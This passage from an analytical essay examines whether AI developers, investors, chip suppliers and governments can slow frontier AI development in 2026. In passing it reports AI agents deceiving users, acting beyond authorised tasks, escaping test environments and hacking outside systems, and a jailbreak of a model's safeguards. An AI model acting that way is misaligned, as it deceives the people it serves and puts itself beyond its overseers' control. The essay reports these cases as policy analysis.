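Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos is a better test. Amodei said the company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", he wrote in a post reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The delay was one of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Another was to keep biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point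 against Anthropic.

He was answering a critic after a backlash over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill, so he had a strong incentive to choose flattering examples. He also did not estimate the cost of the delay, and it is harder for anyone else to do so because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June. A rival may have gained some ground during the four months, but it did not take Anthropic's place in the industry. The delay clearly did not ruin the company, which grew rapidly and went public in November.

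The delay also gave defenders a head start, which did not depend on rivals holding back. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. By then, defenders had been able to use a model of this strength for up to eight months to find and fix such flaws. For the first four of those months, Anthropic kept Mythos from everyone else.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a new model.

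OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back that month, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or does things they never authorised. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of steering than it looks. The English hospitals were in the same position, since their patients wanted the same thing as the reformers. Withholding Mythos mostly protected potential victims of hackers, few of whom were Anthropic's customers. Although a large attack would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, the Mythos delay is the clearer case of a company choosing something that competition would not have produced.

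### What Anthropic does alone

Amodei's essay of September 2026 describes three steps for slowing AI development. First, a frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He writes that some of these agreements are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

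By November Amodei wanted a law as well. He proposed that it require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic meanwhile postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In that time, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

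In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up about two-thirds of a two-month lead if nothing else improved in the meantime. The real loss is probably smaller, because a company can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning.

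Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The wait sets research back by less than its full length, because work continues with the older model. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic does 14 days' worth of work at the old speed during the wait instead of 21, and needs less than five days at the new speed to make up the difference. By the same calculation, the wait Amodei recommends would set it back 20 to 30 days. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said that even a limited delay is enough to keep a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

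These steps come closer than the summer pauses to what David Sacks dared the companies to do, because no emergency forced the companies to take them. Investors did not seem to mind much. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, and rose about 8 percent to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading can have many causes, but a rise would be surprising if shareholders expected a six-week delay to ruin the company.

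### Can competition reward caution?

Amodei argues that a careful company might do well, and that competition pushes some companies towards safety. In what he calls the "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy the practice because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

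The history of Anthropic's policy supports him in part. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy became a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in the outside evaluation group METR after their agents misbehaved, and the White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

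Companies mostly adopted the less demanding practices, though. Working with an outside evaluator takes some staff time and may embarrass the company. A company that promises to stop training for as long as its safeguards fall short could lose the lead, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed that promise from the policy that had helped inspire the others. A race to the top seems to work for practices that help a company's reputation and recruitment more than they set it back. Other practices still need a law, and Amodei reaches roughly the same conclusion in his November essay.

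Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy. It works best for the leading company, but a company that stays in the lead speeds up everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and induces others to do both. If the safety standard at the top is still too low, that is a bad bargain. Amodei's footnote strengthens the objection, since he says there that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Whether Anthropic should give up the lead then depends on how much influence it would lose and how much everyone else would slow down, and nobody has measured either.

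### Agreeing on a limit and measuring it

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and said that its own pause in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, had come "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

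It does suggest a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct words in a four-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the same as if each word had a probability of 1/4. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, meaning that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in November. He acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

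Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by offering to work on shared measures and publishing the company's data on pretraining loss, which contains the same information as perplexity. But Kaplan argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that basing a limit on this measure has three drawbacks. According to his figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

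Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that the number being tracked gets worse but the model doesn't. He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of the incidents in 2026. Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research.

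Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have been improving 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If a limit on perplexity slowed progress to that rate, a year's progress would take 23 months, or between 16 and 34 months across the range. Ivanov treats halving the speed as the most such a limit could achieve, because companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning once it was in place. The estimate may not carry over to closed models at all. Even so, an imperfect limit that stretched a year's progress to 16 months would achieve far more than any pause a company took alone in 2026.

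### Whom a shared slowdown would suit

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine. He believes Amodei wants "to keep going full speed ahead". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a freeze on new ones, while a company without a good model would have little to sell. Amodei's September essay gives readers some reason to suspect this, since he presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

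These suspicions conflict, because a company can't secretly want both to race and to stop. But a company could call for a pause that it expects will never happen, get credit for caution, and keep racing while blaming its rivals. Such a company would benefit from saying "We cannot stop alone", or from saying, as OpenAI did in June 2026, that the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI set the pace of its own training without consulting anyone else.

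The claim can be convenient and still be true. Simpson, the Victorian box maker, would also have gained from a law that closed his rivals' workshops in the evening, and he was right about what would happen if he closed alone. But the claim's convenience is a good reason to give more weight to what a company has given up. Anthropic postponed its next model in November without any assurance that its rivals would do the same, which is hard to explain if the call for a slowdown was only for show.

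Karpf's complaint applies even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. He thinks public regulation should set the pace of frontier development, rather than whichever company is winning. The public had no say when Anthropic chose 14 days over 60 or 90, though it would share the consequences. In its proposal, OpenAI leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't explain how society would decide. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" is needed instead of case-by-case decisions.

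### What one company could achieve by stopping

Anthropic conceded in June that a pause by a single company would be easier to arrange than a joint one, but argued that a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* summarizes Anthropic's argument as being that a lone pause would shift the frontier instead of slowing it. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

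Suppose the leading company pauses for six months while its closest rival, one month behind, and open-weight developers, three months behind, keep up their pace. The world's best model then arrives about a month later than it would have without the pause. After three months, anyone can download a model as good as the leader's last one before the pause. Continuing the pause for another three months would do the company a lot of harm while doing very little to hold back AI development.

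The true gap is probably longer than three months, because Raschka compared models that are on sale, and companies can hold back better ones. Anthropic had Mythos for four months before offering it to the public. Rivals might also slow down somewhat when the leader does, as they do in Gan's model, especially if they have been copying the leader's methods. But even with both effects, a pause by one company would not cause a long pause worldwide.

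A shorter delay can still be worthwhile because it gives people time to repair software, improve safeguards and learn how the new models fail before open-weight models catch up. The companies' actual delays were of this kind, and each allowed much other work to continue.

| What the company delayed | For how long | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **General release of Mythos** | About four months | Use the model itself and sell older ones |
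| **OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models due for release** | Two weeks | Run smaller experiments and sell its products |
| **A new Astra model, after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1** | About a month | Train the replacement |
| **Pretraining of Anthropic's next model** | At least six weeks | Improve existing models |
| **Use of Anthropic's new models in its research** | 14 days per model | Do the research with the previous model |

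The strict claim that no AI company can slow down on its own is false. In February 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. Anthropic did so before the end of that year, and it still kept its customers and staff and had a successful stock market debut.

The record fits much better with the weaker claim that a company can hold back for about as long as its lead lasts. None of the delays clearly outlasted the company's lead. Competition also seems to affect companies' promises more than their conduct. Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop for as long as safety required, then chose delays that it could sustain and could end when it liked. A company that knows it may have to stop for a year has to worry about a full year's losses, whereas one that stops for six weeks can then reassess in light of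 what its rivals are doing.

No company has held back a model for longer than its lead over its rivals, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. Anthropic may be the first to do so. Amodei has said that the company will postpone its next model again if its safeguards are not good enough by January, and its rivals have not promised to wait.

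## What investors, chip suppliers and governments have been able to change

In June 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in its newest model or take the model off the market. Anthropic refused, and the government then forced it to withdraw that model and a related one for nineteen days. Outsiders can evidently stop a company from selling a product. Setting the pace of AI development is harder, because a company can keep training models that it isn't allowed to sell. Choosing the direction requires getting companies to build or permit something they otherwise wouldn't. If an outsider could do any of these things for long despite competitive pressure, that would be evidence against the claim that competition drives AI development beyond any single actor's control.

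### Investors and the autumn fall in AI shares

Investors could slow AI development by supplying less money, but for most of 2026 they supplied more. According to Reuters, the Bank of England said in November that the largest cloud companies, which build many AI data centres, were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year.

Debt makes it harder for AI companies to slow development. A company that raises $100 billion by selling shares can choose not to pay shareholders in a bad year. If it borrows the same sum at 5 percent, it owes $5 billion in interest every year, whether or not it has a new model to sell. If companies agreed to slow down together, they would not lose customers to each other, but they would still owe the interest.

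The Bank also called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer pays the $10 billion to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's chips. The cloud company and the chip maker together report $18 billion in sales, though no customer outside the circle has paid anything. If one of the three gets into trouble, the other two lose money. A developer in such a circle would find it hard to slow down alone, because its suppliers and investors depend on its spending.

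AI shares fell sharply that autumn. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record. Chip company shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The last worry is an example of what Fred Block described, since investors were reacting to a policy that nobody had yet passed.

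By early December there was no clear sign that building had slowed, but it was too early to expect one because companies order chips and data centres long in advance. A lower share price also doesn't reduce the money a company has already raised, though it makes raising more money more expensive. To raise $10 billion, a company has to issue 100 million new shares at $100 each, or about 133 million at $75.

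Even if the fall in share prices slows building in 2027, investors won't have steered AI development, because nobody chose the slowdown. A single investor can act deliberately, but with little effect. Selling shares in a reckless company passes them to another owner, and the company keeps its money. Refusing to supply new money would hurt the company more, but only if other investors refused too, so investors also face a collective action problem.

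Warnings about danger don't seem to have deterred many investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI, which had postponed its own stock market debut, was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay may have given OpenAI's managers more freedom, but it didn't leave the company with less money to spend.

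A financial regulator could act on investors' worries, for instance by requiring banks to hold more capital against loans for data centres. That would deliberately slow AI development, though the aim would be to protect the banks.

### Chips and the companies that make them

Developers can seek money from many sources, but very few companies supply advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of those. If ASML or TSMC delivered less, nearly every frontier developer would eventually have to slow down. Nvidia has less power over Google, which designs its own chips.

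These companies can also afford to turn customers away. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, about 56% of revenue, according to Xinhua. But Nvidia earns more when developers race, and Jensen Huang thinks each developer should decide its own pace. Nvidia's position shows that a lack of close competitors doesn't make a company want to slow AI development.

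Governments have used this bottleneck more than the suppliers have. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Chinese developers got around the chip restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The workaround follows from Land's fourth step, but a government's move to close it does not.

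The new rule could have a large effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely. If each new Moonshot model came out three months behind the best closed model, going from a release every six months to one every year would raise Moonshot's maximum lag from nine months to fifteen. The lag could be longer if having fewer chips also made each new model worse.

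*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the controls can do this only at the right chokepoints. The chip supply is an obvious one.

A government can therefore change how fast some companies develop AI. In this case, though, the companies are foreign, and the United States has a competitive reason to hold them back. The export controls block sales that Nvidia wants to make, so they are evidence that states can override markets, but not that a state can restrain its own companies when it fears falling behind. The controls could make such restraint easier by lengthening the American lead, if the leading companies used the extra time to be careful.

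### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export law on an American company's AI models for the first time. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

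Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic, rents it computing power and develops its own models, reportedly set this off. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. If so, the investor with the most visible effect on AI development in 2026 achieved that effect through the government rather than by withholding money.

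A tester had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and the two sides disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks said it could make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had put sales ahead of safety. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

Commerce could act without a new law or public rule by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters against particular buyers, such as those suspected of links to weapons of mass destruction, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California also counts as exporting it to the engineer's home country,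 so the letter could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

It is less certain that export law applies to ordinary customers, because they never receive the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein thinks an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, but it is far from clear that using a model over the internet does. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. Anthropic complied despite this uncertainty, so the government could stop the product before anyone had settled whether it had the authority to do so.

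In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this returned things to how they were before the order. But Anthropic promised to show the government its future models before release, and agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

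Competition and commercial interests probably helped keep the withdrawal short. Rozenshtein says the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would be slower to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The administration was running a programme to promote American AI exports. The government could stop the product, but it had reasons not to stop it for long, and those reasons are close to the ones behind the system-level claim.

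### Permission without a licensing law

The order continued to affect what companies did. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, such a request was voluntary "in name only".

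President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reporting because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The version he later signed on 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. By July the administration was deciding who could use new frontier models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that it gave approvals. In August the government completed its framework for reviewing models but didn't publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know in October which models it covered.

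The framework gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Even if every review took the full 30 days, development might hardly slow down. A company that finished one model on 1 March and the next on 1 June would release them on 31 March and 1 July. Customers would get each model a month later, but the company would still produce one every three months. It would lose some revenue and might have to change a model that failed the review. A delay before release slows development only if the company has to wait before starting the next model, as Anthropic does for 14 days under its own rule.

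Governments can also use the power to stop products for purposes other than safety. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order against Anthropic as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A secret framework provides little protection against either.

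### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he prefers for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document asks companies that train frontier models to set up four layers of control:

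1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release. They should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

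The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Sacks presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still train its next model at full speed, provided its controls kept up. But the accord might change how companies behave. An auditor's report gives directors a written record of a danger, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know about it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models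 began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly could have acted on them.

The choice of auditor may be the weakest part. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as America's exhaust-test stations. Auditors would have less to fear from reporting bad results if a government assigned them or if all the companies paid them through a common fund.

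### Europe and China

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $47 billion in revenue, the figure Timcke gives for Anthropic in mid-2026, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. In the safety-law example, testing and delay would have cost the company $130 million. It would spend that much to avoid a $1.4 billion fine if it thought the chance of being fined was above about 9 percent.

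The Commission has yet to show that it will use these powers against a leading developer. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it was planning to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe can control what companies sell there but has little say over testing, which is when these accidents happened.

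China already controls which AI services its public can use. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, largely so that the government can control political content. The rule has stayed in force despite fierce competition among Chinese developers. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A law that covered training could affect the pace of AI development as well as the use of AI, but the agency has announced only a plan, and China is also promoting the spread of AI.

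### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law makes companies more dependent on governments if they want to slow AI development together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and American courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. If the leading developers agreed to release no more than one model a year, customers would get fewer new products and might pay more for the old ones.

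Safety isn't necessarily a defence for companies that agree not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society whose members had agreed not to compete on price for engineering work. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court said, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who thought it unsuitable for a particular industry should ask Congress for an exception. An AI company would be making much the same argument as the society if it claimed that competition itself made AI dangerous.

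Competition regulators have good reason to distrust agreements between companies to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do it. AI companies could similarly use an agreement on the pace of development to avoid competing on safety.

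Some forms of cooperation are still possible. Companies can usually share information about accidents and develop common tests. The Commission allowed Europe's washing machine makers to agree in the late 1990s to stop making their least efficient models, because buyers saved on electricity and the environment benefited. A company can also slow down alone and watch whether its rivals follow, as the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do to keep each other to a safe speed. But public offers to slow down if others do can draw scrutiny from American regulators, who have treated similar offers about prices as invitations to collude.

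The US government could remove most of these obstacles. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law, or make them unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every developer. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but no one has tested whether it could cover an agreement to slow AI development. Companies therefore struggle to agree partly because of competition and partly because of a law that the government could change.

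### Governments that regulate and race

Trump cited China both when he delayed the reporting order and when he refused calls for a slowdown, which shows why the government might not want to constrain AI development. If both governments reason this way, each faces the same choice as a company in the two-company table, and neither can count on a higher authority to change the payoffs.

Chinese critics have described American proposals for pacing AI development as a Cold War tactic. They have some grounds for suspicion. Amodei's plan would preserve the American lead, as the American plan for atomic energy would have done in 1946, and the United States has tightened its chip controls at the same time. Those controls may give American companies more time to be careful, but they may also make it harder to reach any agreement with China.

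The US and Chinese governments share some fears. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In a stag hunt, shared fear makes an agreement easier to reach. But a party journal can print a warning without the state slowing Chinese developers, so the United States can't tell from the essay how China would behave.

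A US–China hotline for AI incidents is a more practical form of cooperation. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. The Chinese government could easily mistake this for an attack, and a quick call might keep it from retaliating and starting the kind of accidental war that Critch describes. But a hotline doesn't show either country how fast the other is training new models, and it doesn't limit what either can do. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first agreement to limit nuclear weapons.

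### Which powers outsiders have shown

| Who acted | What changed | Kind of power | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US government** | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Stopping a product | 19 days |
| **US government** | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to chosen partners | Delaying a product | 12 days |
| **Dutch and US governments** | Chinese developers had fewer advanced chips | Slowing foreign rivals | Since 2019 for machines and 2022 for chips, with changes |
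| **Chinese government** | Chatbots need registration before public release | Controlling use | Since 2023 |
| **European Commission** | Developers face fines and loss of market access | Stopping a product, so far unused against a leading developer | Since August 2026 |

Governments have shown most clearly that they can stop a product. The American cases were brief, but the Chinese rule has lasted for years and burdens companies that compete hard with one another. That rule is evidence against the broadest form of the system-level claim, though a government that wants to control political speech has a stronger motive to keep a rule in place than one worried about a distant accident.

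The evidence on whether governments can change the direction of AI development is mixed. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Defense Department then named the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. Anthropic kept its conditions on how its models were used, but the government could turn to another supplier, and Anthropic lost any say in what the military bought instead. When companies compete for a government's business, the government has more influence over the direction of AI than any one of them.

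No outsider has yet made the leading American developers train new models more slowly, but the US government has not tried, so this doesn't show that it's impossible. The government also has no obvious legal tool for doing so. Export law let the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two models, but it doesn't give the department a general power to limit how fast Americans train models in the United States. The government would probably need an act of Congress to do that, and it would have to keep the law in force while China's developers were still trying to catch up.
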